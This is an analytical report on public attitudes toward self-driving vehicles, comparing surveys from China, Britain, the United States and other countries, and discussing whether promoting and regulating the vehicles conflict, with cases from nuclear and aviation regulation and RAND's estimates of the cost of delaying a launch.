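Distrust explains the demand for oversight much better than support for promotion. People who suspect a company of cutting corners have little reason to want it subsidised, unless they think the subsidy would give the government some control over it. In the British survey, people who distrusted the companies were considerably less likely to want the technology developed at all (a correlation of −0.52). People who had confidence in decision-makers in general, including governments and companies, were more likely to want it (0.47).

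Evidence of distrust in companies is also mixed, since about half of British respondents had at least medium confidence in those companies as decision-makers. Comparisons with other research are difficult because little of it deals with vehicles. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that people's trust in institutions can act as a proxy for their confidence in AI systems, but only 10 of the 251 works it reviewed are about self-driving vehicles.

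### Cheaper rides

Riders benefit from a subsidy if it lowers fares. In Wuhan, far more people found the existing robotaxi fares affordable than said they would keep using robotaxis often if they cost as much as taxis. Riders may also support strict rules because they expect the company to pay for compliance.

In the Toronto poll, 15 per cent of respondents chose a Waymo and 71 per cent a car with a driver when both cost $20 and arrived at the same time. When the Waymo was $5 cheaper, 27 per cent chose it and nearly 60 per cent still chose the driver. The 25 per cent discount almost doubled the share choosing the Waymo, but only about one in seven (12 ÷ 85) of those who had not chosen it at equal prices switched to it.

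The question did not say who would pay for the discount, so people who chose the cheaper ride did not necessarily want taxpayers to fund it. Preferring low fares is also no reason to want stricter rules. Support for public control does not seem to depend on being a customer either, since Batur and Pendyala found it equally common among Americans who had and had not ridden in a self-driving car.

### Four packages

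Suppose a pollster offered one person four packages and asked for a ranking:

- **Both:** a subsidy and strict rules.
- **Subsidy only:** a subsidy and light rules.
- **Rules only:** strict rules and no subsidy.
- **Neither:** light rules and no subsidy.

The subsidy would cut fares and bring more vehicles into use sooner, at a small cost to taxpayers. The strict rules would make companies prove their vehicles are safe before starting a service, delaying it by a year and raising fares slightly. Each reason then implies a ranking.

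| Reason | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional acceptance | Both | Rules only | Neither | Subsidy only |
| High safety bar | Both | Rules only | Neither | Subsidy only |
| Two roles: answering as a passenger | Subsidy only | Both | Neither | Rules only |
| Two roles: answering as a pedestrian | Rules only | Both | Neither | Subsidy only |
| Distrust of companies | Rules only | Both | Neither | Subsidy only |
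| Low fares | Subsidy only | Both | Neither | Rules only |

People who accept self-driving vehicles only under strict rules rank "subsidy only" last, because it would speed up the arrival of vehicles they don't yet accept. They support the subsidy if it comes with those rules, so they rank "both" first. People who simply like both policies would also rank "both" first, but they would prefer the subsidy alone to neither policy. Asking people to choose between "subsidy only" and "neither" would therefore separate the two groups.

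People torn between two roles, such as passenger and pedestrian, rank "both promotion and regulation" second in each role, never first. This gives it the best average rank of the four options, so it is a natural compromise. An ordinary survey may not require them to compromise, because they can agree with a statement about funding while thinking as passengers and with the next one, about safety, while thinking as pedestrians.

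### Which reasons the data can separate

The surveys suggest that distrust and the desire for low fares are not the main reasons people want both promotion and regulation. Either motive alone should lead a person to support one policy and oppose the other. But in Wuhan, few respondents took opposite sides on funding and stronger oversight, and more than half supported both. Distrust better explains public opinion in the United States and Britain, where demand for regulation is strong and there is little or no evidence of support for subsidies.

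The Wuhan figures also raise a problem for conditional acceptance. Most respondents there supported public funding while saying that existing oversight was too weak. If their support had depended on strong rules, they would have had a reason to withhold it until the rules improved. But they may have been imagining a future in which the government provided both, and the funding statement did not specify what rules would accompany the money.

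Existing data can't distinguish conditional acceptance from a high safety bar. A person who wants much safer vehicles is setting a condition, and both reasons predict the same ranking of the four packages. The British finding that supporters ask for more safety fits either reason, as does Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that people who saw AI as risky had a stronger preference for safety over innovation.

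An experiment could separate these reasons by telling a random half of respondents that independent investigators had found the vehicles five times as safe as human drivers. People who cared only about the level of safety would have less reason to insist on strict rules, while those who wanted a human on board, or someone to hold responsible after a crash, would still insist on them. To test for the conflict between roles, the pollster could ask some respondents to imagine a child who often rides in the vehicles and others to imagine a child who walks to school beside them. If the first group favoured "subsidy only" and the second "rules only", much of the support for both policies would come from people answering each question in a different role.

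## How attitudes differ between countries

In surveys that ask the same question in several countries, people in China and India usually say they are far more comfortable with self-driving cars than people in Britain, Germany and the United States do. Online surveys have shown this gap since 2014, years before anyone could pay for a ride in one. Part of the gap probably comes from who answers online surveys. Hardly any multi-country survey asks about subsidies or safety rules for the vehicles, so there is no direct international test of whether people want both.

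### Cars, buses and trains

In November 2026 YouGov published a study of Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Singapore, Spain and the United States. Britons were the most wary, with 73 per cent uneasy about driverless cars. Singapore was the exception, with 43 per cent viewing them positively, according to AutoSpies' *The Verdict Is In And The Brits Lead The World* (2026).

Press reports disagree about what the 73 per cent were uneasy about. AutoSpies says they were uncomfortable with allowing the cars on British roads, while Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, says they were uncomfortable with riding in one. Jervis also reports that Britons feared job losses most. Stricter safety rules would not address that fear, so part of the British opposition may not depend on safeguards.

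A larger survey by Ipsos (2026) found similar results. In November and December 2025, it asked 23,722 adults in 31 countries whether they agreed that they would feel safe riding in a self-driving car. On average, 36 per cent agreed and 36 per cent disagreed. Among the eight countries in YouGov's survey, Singapore again came first, with net agreement (agreement minus disagreement) of +19 points. Net agreement was −28 in Britain and −37 in France, so Britons may not be the most wary.

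YouGov's study also covered buses, trains and metros. Its companion results for London, *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology*, show that most people would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board. An older study by the law firm Kennedys, *The future of transport*, compared attitudes to different kinds of self-driving vehicle in six places. The table gives the share of people who were somewhat or very comfortable with each, as reported in LondonLovesBusiness' *Britons lag behind rest of world in support for driverless cars*.

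| | Mainland China | Singapore | Australia | United States | Britain | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a driverless car | 66% | 35% | 28% | 28% | 26% | 19% |
| Driverless taxis | 55% | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% | 15% |
| Driverless buses | 56% | 32% | 25% | 24% | 22% | 15% |
| Driverless trains | 59% | 58% | 36% | 28% | 31% | 32% |

People were about as comfortable with driverless buses as with driverless taxis. But in Singapore and Hong Kong, about twice as many were comfortable with driverless trains as with driverless taxis. Both cities already had driverless metro lines, and Kennedys suggest that familiarity explains why people generally prefer automated rail. People in Hong Kong were the least comfortable with every kind of driverless road vehicle and those in mainland China the most, which is a good reason not to attribute the Chinese results to a shared culture.

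### Enthusiasm and concern together

People in the countries keenest on self-driving vehicles can also be among the most worried about them. In *Public Opinion about Self-Driving Vehicles*, Schoettle and Sivak (2014) surveyed 501 to 610 people online in each of six countries. The last three rows of the table show the share who were "very concerned".

| | China | India | Australia | United States | Britain | Japan |
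|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive opinion of the vehicles | 87% | 84% | 62% | 56% | 52% | 43% |
| Very concerned about riding in one | 12% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 26% | 20% |
| Very concerned about the safety consequences of system failure | 68% | 59% | 44% | 51% | 45% | 31% |
| Very concerned about legal liability | 55% | 47% | 33% | 41% | 30% | 21% |

Chinese respondents had the most positive opinion of the vehicles but were also the most worried about system failure and liability, both matters for regulators. This fits what Cai and Wang found in Wuhan a decade later. Few Chinese respondents were very concerned about riding, so a habit of choosing "very" does not alone explain their answers. They may have rated how important failure and liability are rather than how likely problems are.

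Indians were almost as positive about self-driving vehicles as the Chinese but more than three times as likely to be very concerned about riding in them. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI in general requires regulation, and Indian respondents agreed least.

### Who should write the rules

Ipsos asked people in 28 countries whom they most trusted to write rules for self-driving cars. Manufacturers came first with 43 per cent and governments second with 28 per cent, according to *Most Global Consumers are Intrigued by the Idea of Self-Driving Cars*. The survey ran from 27 November to 8 December 2017, a few months before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, so the result is too old to describe current opinion.

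Respondents named the group they trusted most, so the result also doesn't show that they wanted companies to regulate themselves. Someone may believe that engineers would write better rules and still want a government to enforce them. In the 2021 British survey, most people who wanted the companies to regulate also wanted national governments to do so.

In the later Ipsos survey, people in China were the most likely to support measures to encourage people to buy electric cars. Only 11 per cent there thought their government was doing too little to develop electric cars, compared with 37 per cent across all 31 countries. These results make broad Chinese support for promoting self-driving vehicles more plausible, though electric cars are familiar and raise fewer safety questions.

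Countries where more people would feel safe in a self-driving car also tend to have more people who want stricter traffic laws. Across the 30 countries with both figures, the correlation is about 0.64. In Thailand, 66 per cent would feel safe, according to Ipsos' *Your Next Car Might Drive Better Than You*, and 79 per cent want stricter laws. In Germany, more people would feel unsafe in the cars than safe, and only 48 per cent want stricter laws. However, these laws apply to all traffic, not just self-driving cars, and the same pattern would appear if people in some countries were more inclined to agree with survey statements.

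### Who answers the surveys

More people felt safe than unsafe in 13 of the 31 countries Ipsos surveyed. Of those 13, only South Korea had a sample representative of adults under 75. In the other 16 countries with such samples, more people felt unsafe than safe. Ipsos warns that its respondents in mainland China, Thailand, Malaysia, Türkiye, Indonesia and several other countries are more urban, more educated or better off than the public, and that its Indian sample covers only part of the urban population.

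This can't establish that sampling created the gap, because most of the countries with unrepresentative samples are also poorer, and people there may actually be keener on self-driving vehicles. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) helps to separate the two explanations because it included people without internet access. Gallup interviewed 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories for the poll. About 27 per cent expected to feel safe as passengers in a driverless car, and 65 per cent did not.

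Countries ranked very differently in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Globally, nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe* than in the online Ipsos survey four years later. In the Foundation's results, people in Denmark were the most comfortable, at about 45 per cent, with Italy, Spain and Sweden close behind. Indonesians were among the least comfortable, with 86 per cent saying they would not feel safe, which leaves at most 14 per cent who would. In the Ipsos survey, at least 38 per cent of Indonesians must have felt safe, because they outnumbered those who did not by 38 points.

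Lloyd's Register Foundation found that more people would feel unsafe than safe in a self-driving vehicle in every country it surveyed, including China, so no more than 45 per cent of Chinese adults can have felt safe in 2021. In Ipsos's online sample from China, however, favourable responses exceeded unfavourable ones by 39 percentage points.

Internet access accounts for some of this. Among people with the same level of education, those with access were about ten percentage points more likely to feel safe. That doesn't explain the whole change in Indonesia, where the two surveys differ by at least 24 points. Online panels may also attract people who like technology, and some opinions probably did change between 2021 and 2025. The questions also differed. Gallup's interviewers asked people to suppose the cars would exist "in the next few years" and took a yes or no, while Ipsos offered a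 middle answer.

Urban samples do not explain every difference between the surveys. Sweden was among the countries most comfortable with self-driving vehicles in 2021 but scored −32 in the Ipsos survey, even though its Ipsos sample was representative. The gap must come from differences in wording, differences in how people took the survey, or a real change in opinion.

#### Differences within countries

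The International Social Survey Programme, a collaboration of research institutes, asked adults in 29 countries to rate from 0 to 10 how comfortable they would be in a driverless car. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, count answers from 0 to 3 as uncomfortable. On average, 57 per cent of respondents gave such an answer. Americans were more uncomfortable than average, while the Japanese and South Koreans were less so. People in the Philippines were the most uncomfortable, so attitudes differ within Asia. The survey included India but not China or Britain.

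Bautista and colleagues also estimate that differences between countries account for only 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in answers to this question and two others about AI, with the rest due to differences between people in the same country. A share this small is still compatible with large gaps between countries.

To get from one to the other, take a share of 6 per cent. For answers sorted into two groups, the usual model works with log-odds and fixes the variation between individuals at π²/3, or about 3.29. The variation between countries is then:

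3.29 × 0.06 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 0.21

The standard deviation between countries is 0.46. If 57 per cent of people in the average country are uncomfortable, the share should be between 46 and 68 per cent in about two-thirds of countries. A 20-point difference between two countries would therefore be quite ordinary, even though you could predict little about how a person feels from their nationality.

### National habits and translation

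Some of the Ipsos gap may come from how people use a scale rather than what they think about cars. One check is a question unrelated to self-driving vehicles, in which Ipsos asked whether people would support congestion pricing, a charge for driving on busy roads. Across the 30 countries with figures for both, support for the charge correlates at about 0.88 with feeling safe in a self-driving car.

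| Country | Feel safe minus feel unsafe | Support congestion pricing | Support stricter traffic laws | Favourite way to travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | +47 points | 62% | 63% | Public transport |
| China | +39 points | 58% | No figure | Car |
| Germany | −21 points | 30% | 48% | Car |
| United States | −25 points | 32% | 59% | Car |
| Britain | −28 points | 36% | 63% | Walking |

A belief about self-driving software seems unlikely to also make people want to pay to drive into town. Both answers could come from a habit of agreeing with survey questions, or from samples with many educated city dwellers, who tend to like new technology and live near good public transport.

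A habit of agreeing with survey questions can't fully explain the Indian results. Indians were 26 points more likely than Britons to support congestion pricing but no more likely to support stricter traffic laws. If they agreed with everything, the gap on traffic laws should have been large too. Ipsos also interviewed about 1,800 of its 2,200 Indian respondents face to face, while everyone in the other countries answered online, and some people give more agreeable answers to an interviewer than they do online.

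The survey's language may also have affected the results. Schoettle and Sivak translated their questionnaire for China and Japan, where the word used for "concerned" may have been stronger or weaker than the English. In India they used the English version, so only people comfortable in English could take part. About 93 per cent of their Indian respondents had a degree, compared with 41 per cent in Britain.

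Figures within a single report may not measure the same thing. Auto Express' *Only 13% of Europeans would get in a self-driving car, survey finds* describes a survey of six European countries, and also gives figures of 63 per cent for Spain and 34 per cent for Britain. If those two countries were among the six and the samples were equal in size, the average would be at least 16 per cent ((63 + 34) ÷ 6), even if nobody in the other four were willing. The 13 per cent must therefore come from a different question, unless one of the figures is wrong.

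### Testing the proposed causes

At least among internet users, people in China and India have been consistently keener on self-driving vehicles than people in Britain, Germany and the United States. Researchers and commentators have proposed several reasons.

#### Direct experience

Riding in the vehicles or seeing them on the street does not appear to have caused the gap between countries, which existed before anyone could buy a robotaxi ride. In the 2017 survey by Ipsos, 49 per cent of Indians and 46 per cent of Chinese were excited to use self-driving cars, while 31 per cent of Germans and 24 per cent of Americans said they would never use one. Americans remain wary even though the United States has since become one of the two largest robotaxi markets.

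Experience with self-driving vehicles may still explain differences within a country. Americans who have ridden in one support public investment much more than other Americans do, though they may have been more supportive before they rode. Results for driverless trains in Singapore and Hong Kong also suggest that people get used to a driverless vehicle once it is part of daily life, but that took years of uneventful service.

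#### Income growth

People whose lives have improved quickly may expect the next technology to improve them further. That would fit China and India, whose economies have grown fast for decades, but it fits the Philippines and Thailand badly. The Philippines also grew quickly in the decade before the pandemic, yet 88 per cent of people there told Gallup in 2021 that they would not feel safe in a self-driving car, the highest share in the world. Thailand has grown slowly by Asian standards for years but came first in the latest Ipsos survey.

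The German results don't fit the related idea that people welcome a technology when they expect their own country to profit from it. In the *World Risk Poll*, 59 per cent of Germans expected AI mostly to help people in their country over the next 20 years, about the same as the 56 per cent in China. Yet Germans look much more wary of self-driving cars than Chinese people do in the Ipsos results. Only 32 per cent of Americans expected AI mostly to help, so general pessimism about AI might explain some of their wariness of self-driving cars.

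#### Road danger

People in countries with dangerous roads are not consistently more willing to try self-driving cars, even though the cars have to be less safe there to outperform human drivers. China and India fit the expected pattern, as their roads are more dangerous than those in Britain or Germany. But Americans are about as wary as Germans, although Ipsos notes that only Colombia and Costa Rica have a higher road death rate than the United States among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Chile, 74 per cent of people are concerned about road safety in their area, yet slightly more people would feel unsafe in a self-driving car than safe.

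Individual answers point the opposite way from the theory. Lloyd's Register Foundation found that, worldwide, 24 per cent of people who were very worried about being harmed in a crash would feel safe in a self-driving car, compared with 30 per cent of those who were not worried. Road danger could still affect attitudes at the national level, since anxious people may worry about everything, but this finding removes the most natural reason to expect that it does.

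#### Trust in the state

People who trust their government to control risks may be more willing to ride in a self-driving car. The closest available measure covers trust in data protection rather than safety. According to Ipsos, 51 per cent of people in Asia trust their government to have laws that protect personal data as cars become smarter, compared with 42 per cent in Europe and 36 per cent in North America. This is consistent with the broad gap between Asia and the West in attitudes to self-driving vehicles.

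Levels of trust don't explain the differences within the West. Europeans have more trust on this measure than North Americans, but the French, Belgians, Dutch and Swedes are all more wary of self-driving cars than Americans are. Trust in carmakers is also higher in Asia (50 per cent) than in Europe (34 per cent) or North America (31 per cent). The useful distinction may therefore be whether people trust large institutions in general. If so, trust could help explain why someone would accept both subsidies for companies and regulation of them.

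#### Attachment to driving

People who enjoy driving, or can't manage without a car, have more to lose if software takes over. The evidence for this explanation is mixed but somewhat better. Among car owners, 65 per cent in the United States, 64 per cent in France and 59 per cent in Canada say that life without a car would be impossible, and people in all three countries are clearly wary of self-driving cars. In the five countries where people most enjoy public transport, including India and Singapore, more people would feel safe in a self-driving car than unsafe.

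The explanation fails for Britain, where people most enjoy walking, and for China, Thailand and Malaysia, where they most enjoy the car. Few people in Hong Kong own cars, and people there were less comfortable than Britons in the Kennedys poll. A better test would compare people who like driving with people who dislike it within each country. *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles* (Tennant, Stares and Howard, 2019) reports a survey of 11,827 drivers in 11 European countries that included questions on enjoying driving. The survey left out people who don't drive and did not cover China or India.

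### Wuhan beside the United States

Cai and Wang found 78 per cent support for government funding in Wuhan, while 20 per cent of Americans supported public investment, but these figures come from different questions and very different samples. Riders made up 60 per cent of the Wuhan sample and 5 per cent of the Pew Research Center's random sample of Americans, as Bishop reported. Adjusting for the share of riders would still leave differences in age and education between the samples.

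The Wuhan figure also comes from a single city that has a robotaxi service. Opinion in such a city can differ from the national average by as much as pollsters find between countries. Support for allowing robotaxis, for example, was 36 points higher in GrowSF's latest San Francisco poll than in YouGov's national one. If Wuhan's 78 per cent support for public funding were also 36 points above the national level, support across China would be about 42 per cent. Nobody has measured that national figure, and opinion on funding may vary less from place to place than opinion on permission.

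The safety results are another reason not to treat the Wuhan sample as representative of the Chinese public. About 66 per cent of the sample agreed that robotaxis are safe to use, but no more than 45 per cent of people across China told Gallup in 2021 that they would feel safe in a car without a driver. The Wuhan survey's later date and the experience of riding in robotaxis may explain much of the difference.

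For a fair comparison, researchers would ask random samples in Wuhan and San Francisco, and national samples in both countries, the same questions with the same description of the cost. To correct for differences in how people use rating scales, they could also ask everyone to rate the same short description of an imaginary case, known as an anchoring vignette. For example, they could describe a robotaxi service with a stated number of crashes a year and ask how well regulated it is. If people in Wuhan rated it higher than people in San Francisco did, the researchers could adjust for that difference when comparing how the two groups rated their own cities' services.

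## Whether promotion and oversight conflict

Officials have to decide what to do when a company wants to launch a service before the safety evidence is complete. Some critics expect an agency that both promotes the vehicles and regulates them to side with the company. Others reply that strict oversight speeds adoption, because people avoid vehicles they don't trust.

### The argument for conflict

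A dual mandate is a legal duty on one agency both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety. The argument against it has three premises:

1. If politicians judge an agency by how fast a technology spreads, its officials will tend to overlook the risks.
2. The agency depends on the companies for information about those risks.
3. Governments compete to attract the companies, so each has a reason to ask less of them than its rivals do.

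If all three are true, the agency will approve too much too soon. The extreme case is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. The economist George Stigler made the best-known case for this idea in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials who hear mainly from companies may come to see problems as the companies do.

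The premise about adoption is plausible because a minister can count new services and jobs within a year, while nobody can identify the people a stricter test would have saved. But an agency with only a safety duty may be too cautious, because the public blames it for crashes involving vehicles it approved and rarely for crashes that human drivers cause while it is deciding. Removing the duty to promote could therefore replace approvals that are too lax with approvals that are too slow.

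Information is a problem for any regulator. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving vehicles would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives a figure of 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash for 99 per cent confidence that a vehicle is safer than a human driver. That distance implies that human drivers have a fatal crash about once every 105 million kilometres. A vehicle no safer than they are would then have only a 1 per cent chance of getting that far without one:

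e^(−482 ÷ 105) ≈ 0.01

At about 54 million kilometres a quarter, Waymo's cars in California alone would now need about nine quarters to cover that distance, but they are already carrying the public. Before a launch, a regulator has to rely largely on the company's simulations, test records and design documents. Splitting an agency in two does not solve this problem, because a regulator with no duty to promote the technology needs the same documents.

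Some evidence suggests that governments compete with each other. Texas lets companies certify themselves to speed up deployment, while California requires permits and is seeking more data, according to Automotive Fleet. The US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, has said the country is "in a race with China", as quoted in Transportation Today's *NHTSA unveils automated vehicle framework*. Tesla has favoured states with fewer regulatory obstacles, but Waymo has built a large service in California despite the state's permit requirements. A large, rich market can evidently be fairly strict and still keep a company, though a smaller one may have less bargaining power.

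### Two agencies with a dual mandate

The US Atomic Energy Commission is the standard example of an agency that both promoted and regulated an industry. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made commercial nuclear power possible and required the commission to encourage its use and regulate its safety. In the 1960s, a growing number of critics thought the commission's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the safety work.

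The commission first tried to separate the two jobs internally. It put them under different managers in 1961 and moved them to different places in 1963. The criticism continued, and in 1973 the commission itself asked for a legal split. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The NRC and a separate energy development agency began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Critics of nuclear power wanted the split, and so did its supporters, presumably because approval from a regulator that people distrusted did little to help the industry.

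The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a similar pair of duties from 1958. In May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* recounts that critics accused the FAA of letting cost-cutting affect safety, and that the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, asked Congress to re-examine the agency's duties. That October, Congress passed an act with a section called "Elimination of dual mandate".

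The change was smaller than that title suggests. Congress inserted "safety of" before "air commerce" in one provision's heading, according to the amendment notes in *Air Commerce and Safety*. The provision's text still requires the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

These cases are evidence that a dual mandate damages confidence in a regulator, but weaker evidence that removing the mandate prevents accidents. On 28 March 1979, four years after nuclear regulation was separated from promotion, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The old commission had approved the reactor's construction, but the NRC had licensed it to operate. Afterwards the NRC paid much more attention to operator training and to small equipment failures that could lead to severe accidents, so part of the problem had been gaps in regulators' knowledge.

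The FAA also continued to depend on manufacturers after 1996. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Congress has since moved nuclear regulation part of the way back towards promotion. A 2024 law required the NRC to update its mission statement, which now includes "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of civilian nuclear technology. The old statement covered licensing, safety, security and the environment, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*. One NRC commissioner argued in a comment on the agency's website that Congress had left in place both the 1974 law and the agency's status as a regulator that does not promote the industry. The disagreement is over whether approving safe reactors efficiently is a form of promotion or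 just competent regulation.

### Road safety agencies and transport ministries

By its own account, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, does not have a dual mandate. It describes its mission as saving lives, preventing injuries and reducing the economic costs of crashes, through education, research, safety standards and enforcement. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, introduced the agency in almost the same words to a technology industry audience in Las Vegas (Morrison, in *CES*).

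But NHTSA belongs to the Department of Transportation, which has wanted self-driving vehicles on the road under presidents of both parties. In early 2017, the department's web page *Automated Vehicles* described federal policy as a framework for "safe and rapid deployment". Later that year, NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* paired the agency's safety mission with the aim of avoiding unnecessary barriers to innovation. The department now aims to prioritise safety, "unleash innovation" and "enable commercial deployment", according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*.

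NHTSA therefore faces a weaker form of the conflict that the Atomic Energy Commission faced. Its mission gives it no reason to approve a vehicle it doubts is safe in order to help the industry, but its political superiors may want it to. The president appoints both the transportation secretary and the NHTSA administrator, which limits the agency's ability to resist such pressure.

In Britain, promotion and oversight have been closer together. The transport and business ministries set up a joint unit in 2015, the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, which has managed research funding and helped develop safety rules. Most transport ministries have to consider both economic growth and road deaths, so some tension would remain even if a separate agency did all the inspections.

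### Whether oversight helps adoption

People whose acceptance depends on safeguards may be more willing to ride once a competent regulator has inspected the vehicles. Companies may also invest more when they know what they have to prove and how they could lose their permit. Morrison's agency sees its own policy this way. Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* presents reporting crashes and correcting defects as ways to expand the industry without losing public confidence. Bryan Reimer, a transport researcher at MIT, told Assembly Magazine that clear conditions and gradual expansion may be the best way to gain lasting acceptance.

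Polls offer limited support for the idea that regulation builds trust in self-driving vehicles. In 2017 CivicScience told Americans that Congress had voted for legislation to regulate them. Of those who did not already feel safe in one, 20 per cent said they would now feel safer and 56 per cent said they would not. The company concluded that regulation leads people to trust the cars more. But people are poor at predicting how a law will change their feelings, and the poll had no comparison group. The bill that the House of Representatives passed that September would also have made exemptions from federal safety standards easier to get, so the news was partly about promotion.

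In answer to a 2024 survey question about AI in general, 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with it, according to an article in Global Government Forum. The gap between 20 and 72 per cent may come mostly from the questions, since one was about a specific vote in Congress and the other about laws of any kind.

Researchers randomly assigned about 1,400 American adults to imagine one of several new rules, or none, and then asked how comfortable they were with allowing self-driving technology on the roads. One rule required a visible signal whenever a vehicle was driving itself. It raised acceptance among Republicans by about 0.6 points, on questions with a five-point scale, but had no detectable effect among Democrats. The signal made Democrats trust the regulator slightly more but the technology less, perhaps because it seemed like a warning label.

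Another rule required the technology's users to pass a periodic test. It raised acceptance by about 0.4 points among Republicans and 0.15 among Democrats, though the smaller effect could be due to chance. Both rules together raised acceptance most. Rules can therefore increase acceptance, at least in hypothetical scenarios, but the effect depends on the rule and the audience. The user test has no obvious equivalent for a robotaxi, whose passengers do not drive.

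Evidence on how regulation affects investment is mostly circumstantial. Waymo's growth in California shows that a company will invest heavily under a permit system, but it might have invested more under looser rules. Legal certainty is not enough to create an industry. Germany passed a law allowing Level 4 vehicles in 2021, but five years later Europe is still mostly at the trial stage.

### The cost of waiting

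Strict rules can lead to more road deaths if they keep out vehicles that are safer than human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the most detailed case for this in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), which describes a model that estimates annual road deaths with and without self-driving vehicles. The user has to supply assumptions about how much people will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become, how quickly self-driving vehicles will spread, how safe they will be at launch and later, and whether owners can upgrade older ones.

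In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves used the model to compare allowing the vehicles once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Across 500 scenarios, waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long term, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. The 10 per cent threshold also saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

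The table shows two of the scenarios, which appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

| | Launch early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the vehicles drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

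In the early scenario, the vehicles become about 90 per cent safer than human drivers by 2035. Very little of the benefit comes from the launch itself. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving vehicles drove 1 per cent of all miles and were 10 per cent safer, they would prevent about 37 deaths a year (37,000 × 0.01 × 0.10). If they drove 80 per cent of miles and were 90 per cent safer, they would prevent almost 27,000 (37,000 × 0.80 × 0.90). An early launch therefore saves many lives only if it helps the vehicles become this safe and widely used sooner.

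The main question is therefore how the vehicles improve. Kalra and Groves think they improve mainly through driving on real roads, so a ban on wide use also slows their progress. They consider it implausible that the vehicles could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, the condition under which waiting might cause few or no additional deaths.

That assumption now looks less certain. Waymo's fleet is a tiny part of American traffic, yet its cars drive tens of millions of miles a quarter. If a fleet of that size provides most of the experience developers need, a regulator could allow a limited service while strictly controlling its expansion. The RAND result would then be a good argument against banning all driverless services, but a weaker one against expanding them in stages.

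The study also has a possible conflict of interest, because Kalra's husband had co-founded the delivery vehicle company Nuro. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his companies influenced the report.

### When an early launch backfires

The public's reaction may depend on more than the number of lives saved. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* suggests that society might not accept a fall in total deaths if deaths among cyclists rise. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends comparing average death rates and also checking whether the vehicles increase the risk to vulnerable road users.

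A serious crash could also delay vehicles that are safer on average. Kalra acknowledged that a major backlash could halt the industry and possibly cause the greatest loss of life over time. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* offers some evidence for the danger of a backlash, citing research in which news of a self-driving car accident reduced trust, especially among people who had been positive about the technology.

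The length of such a setback is harder to predict. California's suspension of Cruise in 2023 badly damaged that company, but Waymo kept expanding. The Three Mile Island accident is an imperfect comparison because it can't explain all of nuclear power's decline. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before it happened.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on these uncertainties. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that launching robotaxis two years early would save 100 lives a year, or 200 in total. It would also create a 10 per cent chance of a backlash that delays a later benefit of 1,000 lives a year by three years. The expected cost of the backlash is:

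0.10 × 3 × 1,000 = 300 lives

The early launch therefore leads to 100 more deaths on average. It has a 90% chance of saving 200 lives and looking like the right decision, and a 10% chance of leading to 2,800 more deaths overall (3,000 − 200). An official who considered only the most likely outcome would launch too early.

Changing any one of several numbers reverses the result.

| Change to the example | Lives saved by launching early | Expected lives lost to a backlash | Better choice |
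|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 300 | Wait |
| The chance of a backlash is 5% | 200 | 150 | Launch early |
| The backlash lasts one year | 200 | 100 | Launch early |
| Early vehicles save 200 lives a year | 400 | 300 | Launch early |
| Waiting still leaves a 4% chance of a backlash | 200 | 180 | Launch early |
| Early experience brings the later benefit forward by three months | 450 | 300 | Launch early |

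With the other numbers unchanged, the two choices are equal when the chance of a backlash is about 6.7 per cent (200 ÷ 3,000). The comparison depends on the extra chance that comes from launching early. If a later launch would still carry a 4 per cent chance, the early one adds only 6 percentage points. In the last row, which represents the RAND argument, three months of the later benefit would save 250 lives, more than the whole direct gain from launching two years early.

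Nobody knows how likely a backlash is. An agency has a reason to assume the chance is low if it wants rapid adoption, or high if it fears blame for a crash.

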